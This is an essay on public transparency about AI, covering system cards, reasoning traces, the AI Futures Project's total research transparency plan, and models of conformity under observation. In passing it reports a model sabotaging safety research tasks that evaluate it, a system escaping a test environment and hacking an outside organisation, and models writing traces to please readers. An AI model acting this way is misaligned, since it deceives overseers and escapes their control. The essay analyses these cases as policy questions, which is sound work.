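# Public Transparency About AI: Accountability or Performance for an Audience

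## What it means to make AI operations public

Public transparency about artificial intelligence (AI) means that anyone, not only regulators or hired auditors, can see records of how an AI company or AI system works, either live or later. The idea predates AI. Louis Brandeis, later a US Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1913 that "sunlight is the best of disinfectants". That line opens *Cameras in the Courtroom*, a survey of how courts around the world have admitted cameras, by the Federal Judicial Center, the US federal courts' research agency. Lawmakers have so far asked less of AI developers. California's AB 2013 requires them to post high-level summaries of their training data, and the European Union's AI Act contains a similar duty, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

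Some proposals go much further. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040, partly by forcing AI companies to be more open. A supplement to that proposal, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, recommends "total research transparency", which would make nearly all research on the most advanced AI public immediately.

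If anyone could read a developer's experiment logs and the text its systems write while they work, the developer might behave better in some ways and only look better in others. For example, a researcher who expects strangers to read the log may run one more safety test before starting an experiment, and then describe a failed test in a way that makes it sound routine.

### Documents, operations and results

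The most familiar form of disclosure is a document about the company's system. Large developers publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities, risks, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards) runs to more than 200 pages and covers many topics, including weapons-related knowledge, hacking skill, honesty and professional work. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, so the card is a company's account of its own product, but it also draws on outside evaluators and includes unflattering findings, such as that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

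Operations are the work itself: code, experiment logs, live streams of systems at work, and reasoning traces. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Outsiders see little of this from the best-known companies. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, says no setting returns the raw trace; customers get at most a summary written by a different model. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes much the same arrangement, with summaries available on request. Users can read the raw traces of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) describes these traces as sometimes long and confusing.

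A small charity already streams AI operations live. Anyone can watch its AI Village, where more than 15 AI agents (models that act on their own through a computer) pursue goals such as organising a park cleanup. The project has run every weekday since April 2025, for eight hours a day, according to the AI Village newsletter.

Results include the answers users receive, software that works or fails, and accidents. Outsiders can often check these without the company's help, since anyone with an account can try the product. But a good result doesn't show whether the method was good. A release may go well because the safety tests were sound, or because nobody happened to attack the system that month.

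*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) borrows a distinction from David Heald's earlier work on government, between retrospective records, such as quarterly reports, and records that are continuously available in real time. A live stream gives people less chance to polish what they write than later publication does, though it probably also keeps them thinking about the audience for longer.

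### Who might be performing

Performance is conduct shaped by how it will look to an audience rather than by the task. It does not have to involve deceit. A manager might hold a long safety meeting because long meetings look conscientious, and still believe everything said in it.

When a company makes its AI operations public, both its staff and the AI system may perform for the audience. The staff include the researchers who keep the logs, the managers who decide on releases, and the people who write the system card. A model performs if its output changes with signs of an audience while the task stays the same. The term does not imply that the model feels vanity or nerves. Either can perform without the other. A company might publish every trace unedited while the model writes those traces to please readers, or a model might write plainly while the company picks which traces to release.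 Judging whether a log is trustworthy therefore requires asking about both.

### Accountability as a chain

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If there is no possibility of consequences, he argues, the actor is merely providing information, so visibility alone does not make it accountable. The consequences can be informal, and Bovens counts having to give an account in front of television cameras as one of them, so on his view public exposure can itself be part of the penalty.

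Accountability through public records requires that someone can see the conduct, understand it, judge it and impose a consequence. The general public fits awkwardly into Bovens's scheme because he requires the explanation to be given to a specific forum. A log on a public website meets at most the first of these requirements until a reporter, regulator, customer or court takes it up.

A hypothetical developer tests a coding model and finds that it deleted files without permission in 40 of 2,000 runs. If the company publishes only a summary that omits those runs, nobody outside can see the problem. If it publishes every log, the 40 runs may be buried in millions of lines, under an internal error code that outsiders can't interpret. A specialist who decodes them still needs a standard to judge them by. A rate of 2 per cent might be unacceptable in a hospital but tolerable on an isolated test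 machine, and if nobody has set a limit, the company can call the figure normal. Even if everyone agrees that the rate is too high, the model may still go on sale because no regulator has the power to stop it and customers have no better alternative.

Existing disclosures already fail in roughly each of these ways. To see what a developer did, a reader needs some way to know that its record is true. Shen and colleagues point out that nobody can tell by querying a model whether its developer paid data workers what it reported. They call the difference between required disclosures and actual compliance the enforcement gap.

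Readers struggle to understand disclosures when there is too much to read. Even a blogger who regularly reads each new system card admitted, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, to skipping parts of a 319-page one. That card reported outside tests in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to evaluate it. Analysts quoted in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* complained that such setbacks received little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. Anthropic had disclosed the finding, but a hurried reader might not come away knowing it. The AI Village has the same problem on a smaller scale. Binksmith writes in *How the AI Village works* that the organisers miss much of what the agents do and can publicise only a fraction of it, which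 is one reason they opened more than a year of transcripts to researchers. Murray-Rust and colleagues adopt Heald's term "nominal transparency" for information that its audience cannot use, as distinct from effective transparency, which requires readers who can process what they receive.

The later links in the chain from publication to accountability depend on the purpose of disclosure and on who has the power to act on it. Shen and colleagues find a specification gap between what disclosure laws aim to achieve and what they require companies to disclose. A reader who wants to judge whether a developer infringed copyright, for example, may lack the fact that would settle it. Shen and colleagues also describe an impact gap between disclosure and any change in what developers do. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), which examines Canada's algorithmic system for sorting visa applications, makes the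 related point that public registers of government AI can create an appearance of accountability and still leave people unable to understand or contest a decision. This work doesn't measure how often each link fails, but it makes it implausible that publication alone is enough.

### What an audience can do to people

Being watched can lead people to prepare more, work harder or treat others more fairly, which is called the discipline effect. It can also lead them to hold back doubts or unusual views, which is called the conformity effect. Grandstanding is using a proceeding to win outsiders' approval instead of advancing its business.

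All of them could occur in one meeting. Imagine that an AI company publishes the minutes of its discussions about whether to release a model. Knowing this, one engineer reads the test results twice beforehand. Her colleague has a half-formed worry that one of the tests is broken, but keeps it to himself because it would make a bad headline. A director gives a speech about the company's commitment to safety that nobody in the room needed to hear. The published minutes would look excellent, with better preparation, fewer doubts and more talk of safety, but a reader could not tell from them that the most useful remark of the day went unspoken. Conformity is hard to study because the record doesn't show what people held back, so a researcher can only detect it by comparison with a time or a group without the audience.

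### Talk and decisions

It matters whether an audience changes what people decide or only what they say. People who are being watched may give longer speeches, cite more statistics, raise fewer objections or adopt a different tone. Changes in decisions would instead appear in votes, criminal sentences, interest rates or, for an AI company, whether and when it releases a model and how much it spends on testing. Talk is much easier to measure because transcripts are plentiful, so a study can find that openness has large effects on talk without showing that it changed anything else.

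Brazil's Supreme Federal Court makes both its deliberations and its decisions public. Its justices read their preliminary opinions on camera and may revise them after deliberating, and the court then publishes a final judgment online. A justice could lengthen the televised opinion for viewers without changing their vote. An AI system's reasoning trace is the closest thing it has to deliberation, and its decision is the answer it gives or the action it takes, such as editing a file.

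Changes in what people say matter even when their votes stay the same. If doubts disappear from the transcript, the decision is no worse, but outsiders can no longer see how uncertain it was. This damages understanding, the second link of the chain. If the missing doubts would have changed the vote, the damage is greater and extends to everyone the decision affects. Better-prepared speeches are only weak evidence of discipline until some aspect of the decisions also improves.

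### Why look at courts and parliaments

Many public institutions, including parliaments, let cameras in on known dates. Brazil's highest court opened its deliberations to viewers in 2002, Mexico's Supreme Court began televising its own in 2005, and 14 US federal trial courts started a four-year recording pilot in 2011, according to the Federal Judicial Center. These institutions kept records before and after the change, so researchers can compare the same kind of speech or vote from both periods. There is no such date for Anthropic and OpenAI, which withhold even raw reasoning traces from their customers.

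However, a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead because other things change in the same years. For example, new judges arrive, caseloads grow and elections take place. Researchers have two main ways to correct for this.

In a randomized experiment, researchers choose at random who is watched. With enough people, the watched and unwatched groups will be alike on average in everything else, so a later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the watching.

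Institutions seldom allow a lottery of this kind. Participation in the US pilot, for example, was voluntary. More than 70 per cent of the judges and attorneys who took part in a recording favoured recording, while 79 per cent of the judges who did not take part opposed it. These figures don't show whether the cameras changed participants' minds or whether the people who volunteered already liked cameras.

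The usual substitute, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group affected by a reform with the change over the same period in a group the reform did not affect. If written opinions grow from 20 to 26 pages in a court that admits cameras, and from 18 to 21 pages in a similar court that does not, the estimated effect is (26 − 20) − (21 − 18) = 3 pages. The method assumes that both courts would have changed by the same amount without the cameras, which nobody can check directly.

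### Where the comparison with AI fails

A member of parliament who performs for the cameras may want votes, and a judge may want promotion or a good reputation. An AI system doesn't run for election or earn a salary, so if it writes differently for an audience, the cause must be its training or the instructions and other text it receives. A finding that television changed politicians' behavior through fear of voters would therefore not be evidence either way about a model.

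Developers can also retrain a system in response to public disapproval. Officials may change their behavior out of ambition or shame, but a developer can alter a model's tendencies directly. Retraining might correct the conduct people objected to, or it might equally produce a model whose traces read better but whose conduct is unchanged. The two outcomes would look alike from the outside at first, so the difference between talk and decisions matters even more for AI than for parliaments.

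Researchers can also run an AI system again, giving it the same task once with a sign that people are watching and once without, and compare the results. A court cannot have the same judge rehear a case with no memory of the first hearing. Developers can vary the system as well as the setting. Anthropic has outside evaluators test versions of a model with its harmlessness training, without it, or both. The AI Village organisers ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in different supporting software for four months and, Binksmith reports, noticed no major difference in competence. This was an informal check on the software, not on the effect of an audience, but it shows how easily someone can set up a comparison that is impossible with officials.

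The ease of copying AI systems also makes public records of them harder to interpret. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), who examined how outsiders might track AI agents through identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, note that instances of the same underlying system can have different tools and behave differently depending on their prompts. While a transcript of a judge's hearing is at least about that judge, a public log of a model in one setting may be a poor guide to how the same model behaves in another.

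The comparison fits the company's people better, since they have careers and reputations much as officials do. But unlike judges, they also face pressure from rival firms, which would read the same logs for ideas to copy. A researcher who leaves something out of a public record may therefore be hiding it from a competitor rather than from the public.

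## The case for opening AI operations to everyone

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham devoted a chapter to publicity in *An Essay on Political Tactics* (1791), his work on parliaments. He argued that people with power always face temptations to misuse it, and that nothing gives them a steadier reason to resist than the public's attention. He later called the watching public a tribunal. It cannot give its rulers orders, but it influences them, much as young children influence parents who have complete authority over them.

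Bentham's opponents said that the public was too ignorant to judge and that speakers would flatter it instead of reasoning. He replied that people will judge their rulers anyway, so they may as well have the facts. He expected most people to ignore the debates, some to borrow their opinions, and a few to examine the evidence and form the opinions that the others borrowed. He thought flattery would have less effect because people would read the speeches in newspapers, after the excitement had passed and alongside the replies. He also thought publicity had ruined more demagogues than it had made. He allowed some exceptions, such as secrecy when openness would help an enemy.

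When Brandeis wrote the line about sunlight, he was arguing more narrowly that bankers who sold securities should tell buyers how much commission they were taking. He thought filing the figure with a government office was not enough, because investors had to see it. Investors who disliked the commission could then penalize the banker by refusing to buy.

### How total research transparency would work

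The AI Futures Project proposes total research transparency, which would make far more information public than a commission would. The proposal is part of the group's plan for delaying superintelligence, set out in the scenario *AI 2040*. Under the plan, the United States and China agree to slow AI down. *AI 2040* assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. Neither government trusts the other, so each needs to see what the other's AI chips are doing, and the public would see most of it too.

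The plan separates two types of datacenter. Inference datacenters run finished models for customers. Anyone can send a request, but only approved models run there and only their verified outputs leave, which protects the models' weights (trained parameters) from theft. Companies run experiments and train new models in research datacenters. They would still own and operate these datacenters, with several companies sharing a campus, while American and Chinese auditors check that the machines log everything they do.

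Those logs go into two internal databases. The opaque one holds the weights, the model's internal activity, some training data and some training settings, and no human, including the company's own staff, can look inside it. The transparent internal database holds everything else, such as code, prompts and the reasoning traces of AI systems working at the company. Outsiders cannot browse it, but they can request anything in it, and whatever they request goes into a third database that is open to everyone. This transparent public database also records what researchers do on the machines and what the public has requested.

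A university researcher who suspects that a company cut short a safety test could ask an AI system inside the datacenter to search the logs and write a short report. To get the report out, she would have to bid in a continuous auction for upload capacity, which is limited to about 1 megabyte per second. If her bid succeeds, she receives the report and everyone else gets a free copy.

The limit is there to stop someone from smuggling out the weights. One megabyte per second is about 86 gigabytes a day, which is an enormous amount of text, but a thief using the whole channel would still need 23 days to extract a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each. Because capacity is auctioned, the public record contains what somebody was willing to pay to see. A short report needs little capacity, so the price may not matter much, but a critic who wants millions of raw traces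 could lose to a richer bidder.

Outsiders could also run their own experiments. Anyone could buy computing time in a research datacenter and have the same access as a company researcher, for example to test a half-trained model or watch how its error rate falls during training. This goes well beyond what Bentham had in mind, which was letting spectators watch debates from a gallery.

"Total" refers to research, and most customers' conversations would stay private. Operators could run chatbots and ordinary office work without keeping any data, but only on models behind the frontier. Systems that work in dangerous areas, such as robot building or research relevant to engineered pandemics, would have to keep logs. Guards would physically carry those logs to the research datacenters for safety researchers to study.

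### What the public is supposed to add

Much of the case rests on safety cases, which are developers' explanations of why a system will not cause a catastrophe. The AI Futures Project argues that a government official who wants to check a safety case currently has to consult the staff of the company that wrote it, because hardly anyone else has the latest evidence. Showing the evidence to rival companies would help, since they would readily point out a competitor's recklessness, but they would share its dislike of industry-wide rules. If the evidence were public, academics and anyone else with the skill could find mistakes, and officials could choose among many independent analyses.

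The best evidence that more limited access falls short is Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The employee worked on a report about the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to send each company a list of questions, each obviously connected to that risk. It could ask whether a model reasoned in something other than English, but not for anything as open-ended as a detailed description of the training process. Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they liked. For months only a few METR employees could discuss the material, and when more people saw it, they raised many points that the first group had missed. A friend of the author compared the exercise to inspecting a building's security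 without the blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked.

This is one insider's account, and METR did get usable answers. But it points to a real advantage of open records, that outsiders don't need to know in advance what they are looking for. It also suggests that private access can produce a performance too, because answers that have gone through lawyers and publicists are already written for an audience.

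Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, raised a related concern about regulators in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a legal news site. He said a regulator employs only a few people, who may lack expertise or be influenced by the industry, and that it may bully companies it dislikes. If everyone could see what each company was doing, he argued, people would notice when a regulator punished one company and spared another for similar conduct. He also complained that OpenAI was slow to release details after one of its systems broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked an outside organisation. With open logs, other researchers could have started debating the cause at once.

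Open records should also make cheating harder. A company that wants to hide a forbidden training run can learn what a small team of auditors usually checks, but it cannot learn what thousands of strangers will try. Suppose each reader works independently and has a 1 per cent chance of spotting the run. Five auditors would catch it about 5 per cent of the time, while 300 readers would catch it about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The improvement depends heavily on the readers' independence. If all 300 use the same AI tool to search the logs, and the tool misses the run, they may do no better than one reader.

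Openness would also remove much of the reason for AI companies to race for better algorithms. A secret algorithm gives a company a lead over its rivals, but the lead disappears if they can read about it the same day. The AI Futures Project gives the example of "neuralese", reasoning in internal numbers that people cannot read. Many researchers would regret losing readable reasoning traces, but each company has a reason to work on neuralese in case a competitor gets there first. With open research, a company could see that nobody else was trying it. If only government auditors could see the research, a company that had started on neuralese would have a reason to continue and to persuade the auditors that it was harmless.

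A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario thought the opposite was true. Most progress in AI has come from researchers giving their ideas away, the commenter wrote, citing the paper in which Google published the design behind today's language models. On this view, publishing every new algorithm would speed up the field and might give a dangerous one to people with modest computers. Kokotajlo answered that limits on what researchers may tell each other would probably make the public worse at judging AI risks. The project accepts that algorithms would get out, about two thirds of them by its own very rough guess, and its main remedy is for governments to stop companies from developing many new ones. The case for openness therefore depends on the rest of the plan, because a country that opened its laboratories without limiting their progress might weaken the incentive to race but still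 help everyone, including secret projects, move faster.

Finally, supporters expect openness to spread power. Companies in other countries could catch up by reading the published methods, and a developer would struggle to train a secret loyalty into a chatbot, such as a habit of nudging users towards the developer's favourite candidate, because the training record would show it. Kokotajlo made part of this case before the 2026 plan. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he argued that secrecy increases the risk of people losing control of powerful AI and of a few people gaining control of everyone else.

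### Advocates who ask for less

Kokotajlo used to ask for much less. In TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), he and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House on AI, proposed four measures. They had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill the governor had just vetoed, but both thought democratic debate about AI was impossible while the public had no idea what companies were building.

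First, a company would announce when one of its models gained a major new ability, without explaining how. A government institute could publish the news without naming the company. Second, companies would publish the goals and principles they train a model to follow, so that users could tell a fault from an intended behavior. Third, they would publish their safety cases, with redactions to protect trade secrets, so that scientists could criticize them. No regulator would have to approve the safety cases. Fourth, the law would protect employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks.

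Only the fourth of these measures doesn't rely on the company's own account, because an employee who knows that a safety case leaves something out can say so. Total research transparency has a different safeguard, since machines under foreign inspection generate much of the record.

Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* collected similar requests from other advocates after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. They wanted test results detailed enough for outsiders to check, forecasts of coming risks with plans for dealing with them, and protection for whistleblowers. Peter Wildeford, who co-founded a policy institute, complained that AI companies grade their own homework. He also wanted companies to disclose new abilities when they notice them, so the public has time to prepare.

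Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* asks companies to publish information about how far they are automating their own research. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* supports legal requirements for companies to publish safety frameworks and system cards, partly to help policymakers decide whether stronger rules are needed, but it also argues for preserving companies' "agility". A developer can meet those requirements with documents it writes itself, while total research transparency would expose the work those documents describe.

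### Safety research that looks bad

Near the end of its transparency plan, the AI Futures Project warns that total research transparency could encourage "safety theater", with companies behaving differently for the public. A company that could not keep its results private might do less of the safety research that makes it look bad, such as tests that try to catch its models misbehaving. Under filtered transparency, auditors would see the work and the public would get redacted reports, so fewer people would see the embarrassing results.

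The project lists this problem as a drawback but offers no remedy. It recommends total research transparency anyway because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret projects that might benefit from leaked algorithms. Kokotajlo did not raise safety theater in the Lawfare interview. The project's warning is also limited to research that companies avoid. It leaves out researchers who keep doubts out of the logs and AI systems that write their reasoning traces to please readers.

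The design contains a partial answer that its creators do not spell out. If anyone can buy computing time and test the latest model, a company gains less by avoiding an embarrassing test, because a university or a rival can run it. Outside testing would not recover a doubt that an engineer never wrote down, and outsiders may not think of a test that would occur to someone who had worked on the model for a year.

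### What the argument needs to be true

Bentham's argument required only a few careful readers whose opinions others could adopt. The AI Futures Project has some reason to think such readers exist, since most people with the expertise to study AI safety work outside the leading companies and lack access to the newest models. But they would have to read far more than a newspaper's report of a debate. The organisers of the AI Village already miss much of what a small group of agents does. Under the plan, AI systems would do much of the reading, so the public would have to trust the model that searches the logs and decides what belongs in a short report. If that model had the same hidden loyalty as the one under investigation, its report could leave out the evidence. Readers could reduce this risk by asking models from several companies the same question.

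The records must also reflect the real work. Records of computation probably would, because a training run uses many chips for a long time and inspectors from a rival government would have a strong incentive to notice if the logs left it out. People's thoughts and conversations are much harder to capture. The public database would log what researchers do on the machines, but two managers could still agree on a release date over lunch and later record more respectable reasons than their real ones.

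Reasoning traces fall in between. Oza, a reader who admired the plan, argued that today's language models have to write text to carry out long chains of dependent steps, so a trace should contain some of the actual work. How much is uncertain, and training can change the amount. According to Planned Obsolescence, several companies have said they intend to avoid putting too much training pressure on their models' traces, and several have also reported training on them by accident. Open training records would let readers find out whether a company had rewarded its model for traces that looked good, which nobody can learn from the traces themselves.

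Even an accurate record read by experts achieves little unless someone can act on it. The critique *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* argues that this is the least developed part of the plan. The plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's AI work but gives no procedure for deciding what to forbid. In the scenario, a practice becomes unacceptable when most nations, weighted by their bargaining power, agree that it is unsafe. The World Trade Organization, by contrast, has a formal process for settling disputes. If bargaining failed, either superpower could use built-in kill switches to destroy the other's new datacenters, but it would expect to lose its own in return. That response is too drastic to use when a company skips a test.

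Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose, and that he would gladly adopt a better system if someone proposed one. He argued that openness would still be an improvement even if governments had to muddle through case by case. That is plausible, because courts, legislators and customers could also use the records, and a company may fix a fault to avoid a scandal. But this is a weaker claim than saying openness would make companies accountable, because in a scandal the public punishes companies for whatever looks worst, which may not be what is most dangerous.

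Governments would also have to adopt the plan. The AI Futures Project expects leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose it, because the companies would lose their most valuable secrets and the country would lose part of its lead over China. Kokotajlo has put the chance of the whole plan happening at 18 per cent, up from 15 before the July hacking incident. The METR employee who wrote in favour of total research transparency called it "a very tall order" and expected a more limited system built on outside auditors instead.

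## The case that an audience distorts what it watches

Bentham expected public attention to keep powerful people honest. Critics of publicity reply that it also makes them less frank. In 1974, during the Watergate scandal, the US Supreme Court acknowledged that people who expect publication "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances", but it still ordered President Nixon to hand over his tapes. The economist Andrea Prat quotes the passage in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), which analyzes when an audience is better off not watching.

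### What the insiders feared

In October 1993 Congress was considering a bill that would have forced the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to reveal more about how it sets monetary policy. Alan Greenspan (1993), the bank's chairman, told a House committee that opening its policy meetings, or releasing tapes or transcripts of them, would make them "nearly unproductive". He argued that members would stop raising tentative ideas, such as a sharp rise in interest rates, because these could prompt heavy trading even if nobody adopted them. Members would also have to stop mentioning anything that foreign central banks or private firms had told them in confidence. Greenspan thought that delaying publication would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

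He denied that this let anyone escape responsibility. The Fed already published each member's vote, with reasons, and reported to Congress twice a year. He wanted to protect the discussion before the vote, which he feared a public record would turn into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". *Greater transparency at the Fed* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2015) quotes that line and tests the warning. It found that less experienced members were both better prepared and more conformist.

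Greenspan was making a prediction, and he had an obvious interest in his own institution's privacy, but Justice David Souter spoke from experience. In 1996 he told a House subcommittee that a camera would enter the Supreme Court over his dead body. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Souter Won't Allow Cameras in High Court*, he said that cameras in his New Hampshire courtroom had made him hold back in his questioning, in case a question became a ten-second clip on that night's news. Judges often ask questions that don't reflect their own views, to test a lawyer's argument, and a short clip would lose that context. Still, Souter was one judge recalling his own questions, and he did not claim that cameras had changed his rulings. Other judges disagree with him. Fix the Court's *Quotes on Cameras in the Courtroom and Livestreaming Oral Arguments* includes an Ohio chief justice who had broadcast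 cases for almost ten years and called the experience positive.

The political scientists Sarah Binder and Frances Lee are concerned instead with bargaining. They wrote a chapter on deals in Congress for *Negotiating Agreement in Politics* (Mansbridge and Martin, 2013), a report of the American Political Science Association. Congress can combine unrelated policies in one bill, so each party can trade something it cares little about for something it cares about a lot. According to LegBranch's *Is Too Much Transparency Crippling Congressional Deal-Making?* (2016), Binder and Lee think less transparency might make these "integrative solutions" easier to reach.

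Suppose a senator privately offers to accept a higher retirement age in exchange for higher taxes on the rich. If the evening news reports only that she offered to raise the retirement age, her supporters will be furious before she knows whether she is getting anything in return. Something similar happened in 2011, when President Obama and John Boehner, the Republican speaker of the House, tried to negotiate a large budget deal in private. According to SSRC's *Closed-Door Compromise*, leaks undermined the talks, as both sides grew wary of their supporters learning what they might concede.

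Both scholars seem to have made this argument reluctantly. Lee told a House committee in *Congressional Transparency* (2019) that urging caution about openness was not a comfortable position. According to IVN's *Is Open Government a Barrier to Legislative Action?*, the association's task force said that privacy encourages "pondering rather than posturing" but also warned of "serious democratic hazards".

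### Kogelmann's case for secret government

The philosopher Brian Kogelmann goes much further in *Secret Government* (2021). He argues that many defences of transparency are weak and that even the good ones must be weighed against equally serious costs. According to an anonymous review on the blog Astral Codex Ten (2023), his main proposals are that legislators should vote by secret ballot and hold much of their debate behind closed doors.

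Kogelmann starts from an apparent inconsistency in Bentham. Bentham wanted citizens to vote in secret, so that nobody could bribe or threaten them, but he wanted legislators to vote in public, so that citizens could punish them. Kogelmann replies that people can bribe legislators too. A lobbyist who donates to a campaign hoping for an amendment needs to know whether the legislator delivered, and public records show this. If votes and committee work were secret, a legislator could take the money and do nothing. Lobbyists would realise this and stop paying.

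His second argument concerns who reads the records. Corn growers gain a lot from a corn subsidy, so they watch every vote on it. The average taxpayer loses only a dollar or two a year and has little reason to watch. Secrecy would leave both groups equally uninformed. Bentham was content for a few careful readers to inform everyone else, but Kogelmann's example suggests that the most careful readers may be those with something to gain.

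This argument has a weakness, because a lobbyist can still see whether the subsidy passed and might reward the whole committee if it did. Michael Munger, who reviewed the book for the Independent Institute, found closed discussion easier to defend than hidden votes, though he thought Kogelmann's arguments for both held up.

The case for closed discussion is that people solving a hard problem get confused, propose bad ideas and change their minds, all of which is embarrassing in public. The delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 met behind sealed doors and windows. But secrecy can also hide positions that would be harder to take in front of an audience. Delegates from slave states said they would stay out of the union unless it allowed slavery, and they didn't try to justify slavery to the others.

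Kogelmann accepts that secrecy has costs like this, and his chapter *Open versus Closed Deliberation* supports closed debate only if it is properly structured. He rejects releasing transcripts later, because members would still speak for the record. Instead, members would publish their own explanations and criticisms of a decision afterwards, as Hamilton and Madison did in the Federalist Papers. But members could claim to have weighed an objection that they had ignored. Kogelmann therefore wants proportional representation, so that people with many different interests are in the room and can stop each other from sacrificing the interests of those who are absent.

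### How reputation can silence good advice

Greenspan and Souter both described people holding back because of how outsiders might react. This can happen even when the outsiders are neither hostile nor foolish.

Suppose an adviser has to report whether the world is in state A or state B. A has a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. Half of all advisers are competent and see the state perfectly, while the other half guess at random. Viewers hear the advice but never learn the true state, and they assume advisers report what they see.

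Competent advisers see A 70 per cent of the time, and guessers see it 50 per cent of the time. The chance that an adviser who says "A" is competent is therefore 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.25), or about 0.58. For an adviser who says "B", it is 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.25), or about 0.38. An adviser who cares about her career will say "A" even when she sees B, because viewers have correctly noticed that competent advisers say "A" more often. This happens even though the viewers have no preference for A.

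Now suppose that viewers later find out the true state. They then rate an adviser who was right at 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.67, which is the probability that she is competent. One who was wrong gets 0, because competent advisers don't make mistakes. Advisers see B correctly with a probability of 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 and mistakenly with a probability of 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175. An adviser who sees B and doesn't know which type she is should therefore put the chance of B at 0.225 ÷ 0.4, or about 0.56. Her expected rating is about 0.38 if she says "B" and 0.29 if she says "A", so she does best to say "B", which is also the most useful thing she could say.

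Conformity can do more damage than the drop in overall accuracy suggests. Advisers who always say "A" are right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for honest advisers. But they never catch state B, which honest advisers catch three times out of four. If B is a rare disaster, the conformists never give the warning people consulted them for.

### Prat's model

In this example, conformity disappears once viewers know the outcome, but Prat shows that this isn't always true. He finds that an audience that sees both a decision and its consequence can end up worse off than one that sees only the consequence.

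His numerical example is abstract, but it fits a fund manager choosing whether to buy a share. The share is equally likely to rise or fall, and half of all managers are able. An able manager always recognises a share that will rise but can only guess about one that will fall. Other managers guess every time. The right decision is to buy a share that will rise and pass on one that will fall.

If investors learn only whether the decision was right, a correct decision raises their estimate of the chance that the manager is able, from 1/2 to 3/5, and a mistake lowers it. Managers therefore follow their own judgement and are right 5/8 of the time.

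If investors can also see whether the manager bought the share, and expect managers to follow their own judgement, they would estimate the chance that the manager is able as follows.

| Manager's decision | Share rises | Share falls |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Pass | 0 | 1/2 |

If the share rises, a manager who bought it looks better than one who passed, and if it falls, the buyer looks no worse. So even a manager who privately expects the share to fall buys it. Investors can work this out, so they stop treating a purchase as a sign of ability. Managers are then right only half the time, and investors learn nothing about which of them are good.

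The pressure has a different cause in each example. The adviser says "A" because A is more common. In Prat's example, rises and falls are equally common, but able managers stand out only when a share rises, so deciding to buy suggests ability. Prat's investors also understand the managers' strategy, whereas the viewers in the adviser example naively assume the adviser is honest.

Prat's analysis supports openness about decisions in some cases. If an able manager could also recognise at least three quarters of the shares that will fall, managers would go back to following their own judgement even when investors could see their decisions. Openness would then do no harm and would help investors find the able managers. He also shows that it is safer to let an audience see decisions when it is more likely to learn their consequences. A health reform is a difficult case because everyone can read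 its provisions immediately but its effects take years to appear. Prat advises against revealing a decision before its consequences are known, and he notes that Sweden, despite its strong freedom of information law, withholds the papers behind a decision until officials carry it out.

This advice is hard to follow. Once someone has made a decision, the audience always gains by looking at it, so it will be tempted to break a promise not to look. Prat finds that this temptation is often greatest in the cases where looking would have done the most damage.

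The model also leaves out effort. Being watched can't make Prat's managers study harder, so he cannot say whether such a discipline effect would outweigh the conformity. As possible evidence, he cites a 1992 study in which US pension funds did worse than mutual funds, even though pension investors are usually professionals who discuss strategy with their managers. That result fits his theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

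### Why visible politicians pick divisive issues

An audience can also change what people work on. Ash, Morelli and Van Weelden (2017), in *Elections and Divisiveness*, imagine a politician with limited time and two problems. One is a problem everyone wants solved, such as a crumbling bridge. The other is a divisive issue, such as abortion, and voters aren't sure where the politician really stands on it.

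Voters learn nothing about a politician's opinions when she fixes a bridge, because any politician would want it fixed. Working on abortion shows them that she agrees with the majority. If she badly wants to be re-elected, she will work on abortion and neglect the bridge, even if every voter cares more about the bridge. Ash and colleagues call this posturing. Politicians who privately disagree with the majority will copy her, so voters get a worse bridge and still can't tell who agrees with them.

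Hiding how politicians spend their time can help if they have enough time. A politician who disagrees with the majority can fix the bridge and spend the remaining time on abortion policy, because voters will suspect her only if that policy doesn't change. But if she has too little time to be sure of finishing either job, hiding her effort makes things worse. She still avoids the bridge, since fixing it would reveal that she disagrees with the majority, and she also does less on abortion because she can blame bad luck when nothing changes.

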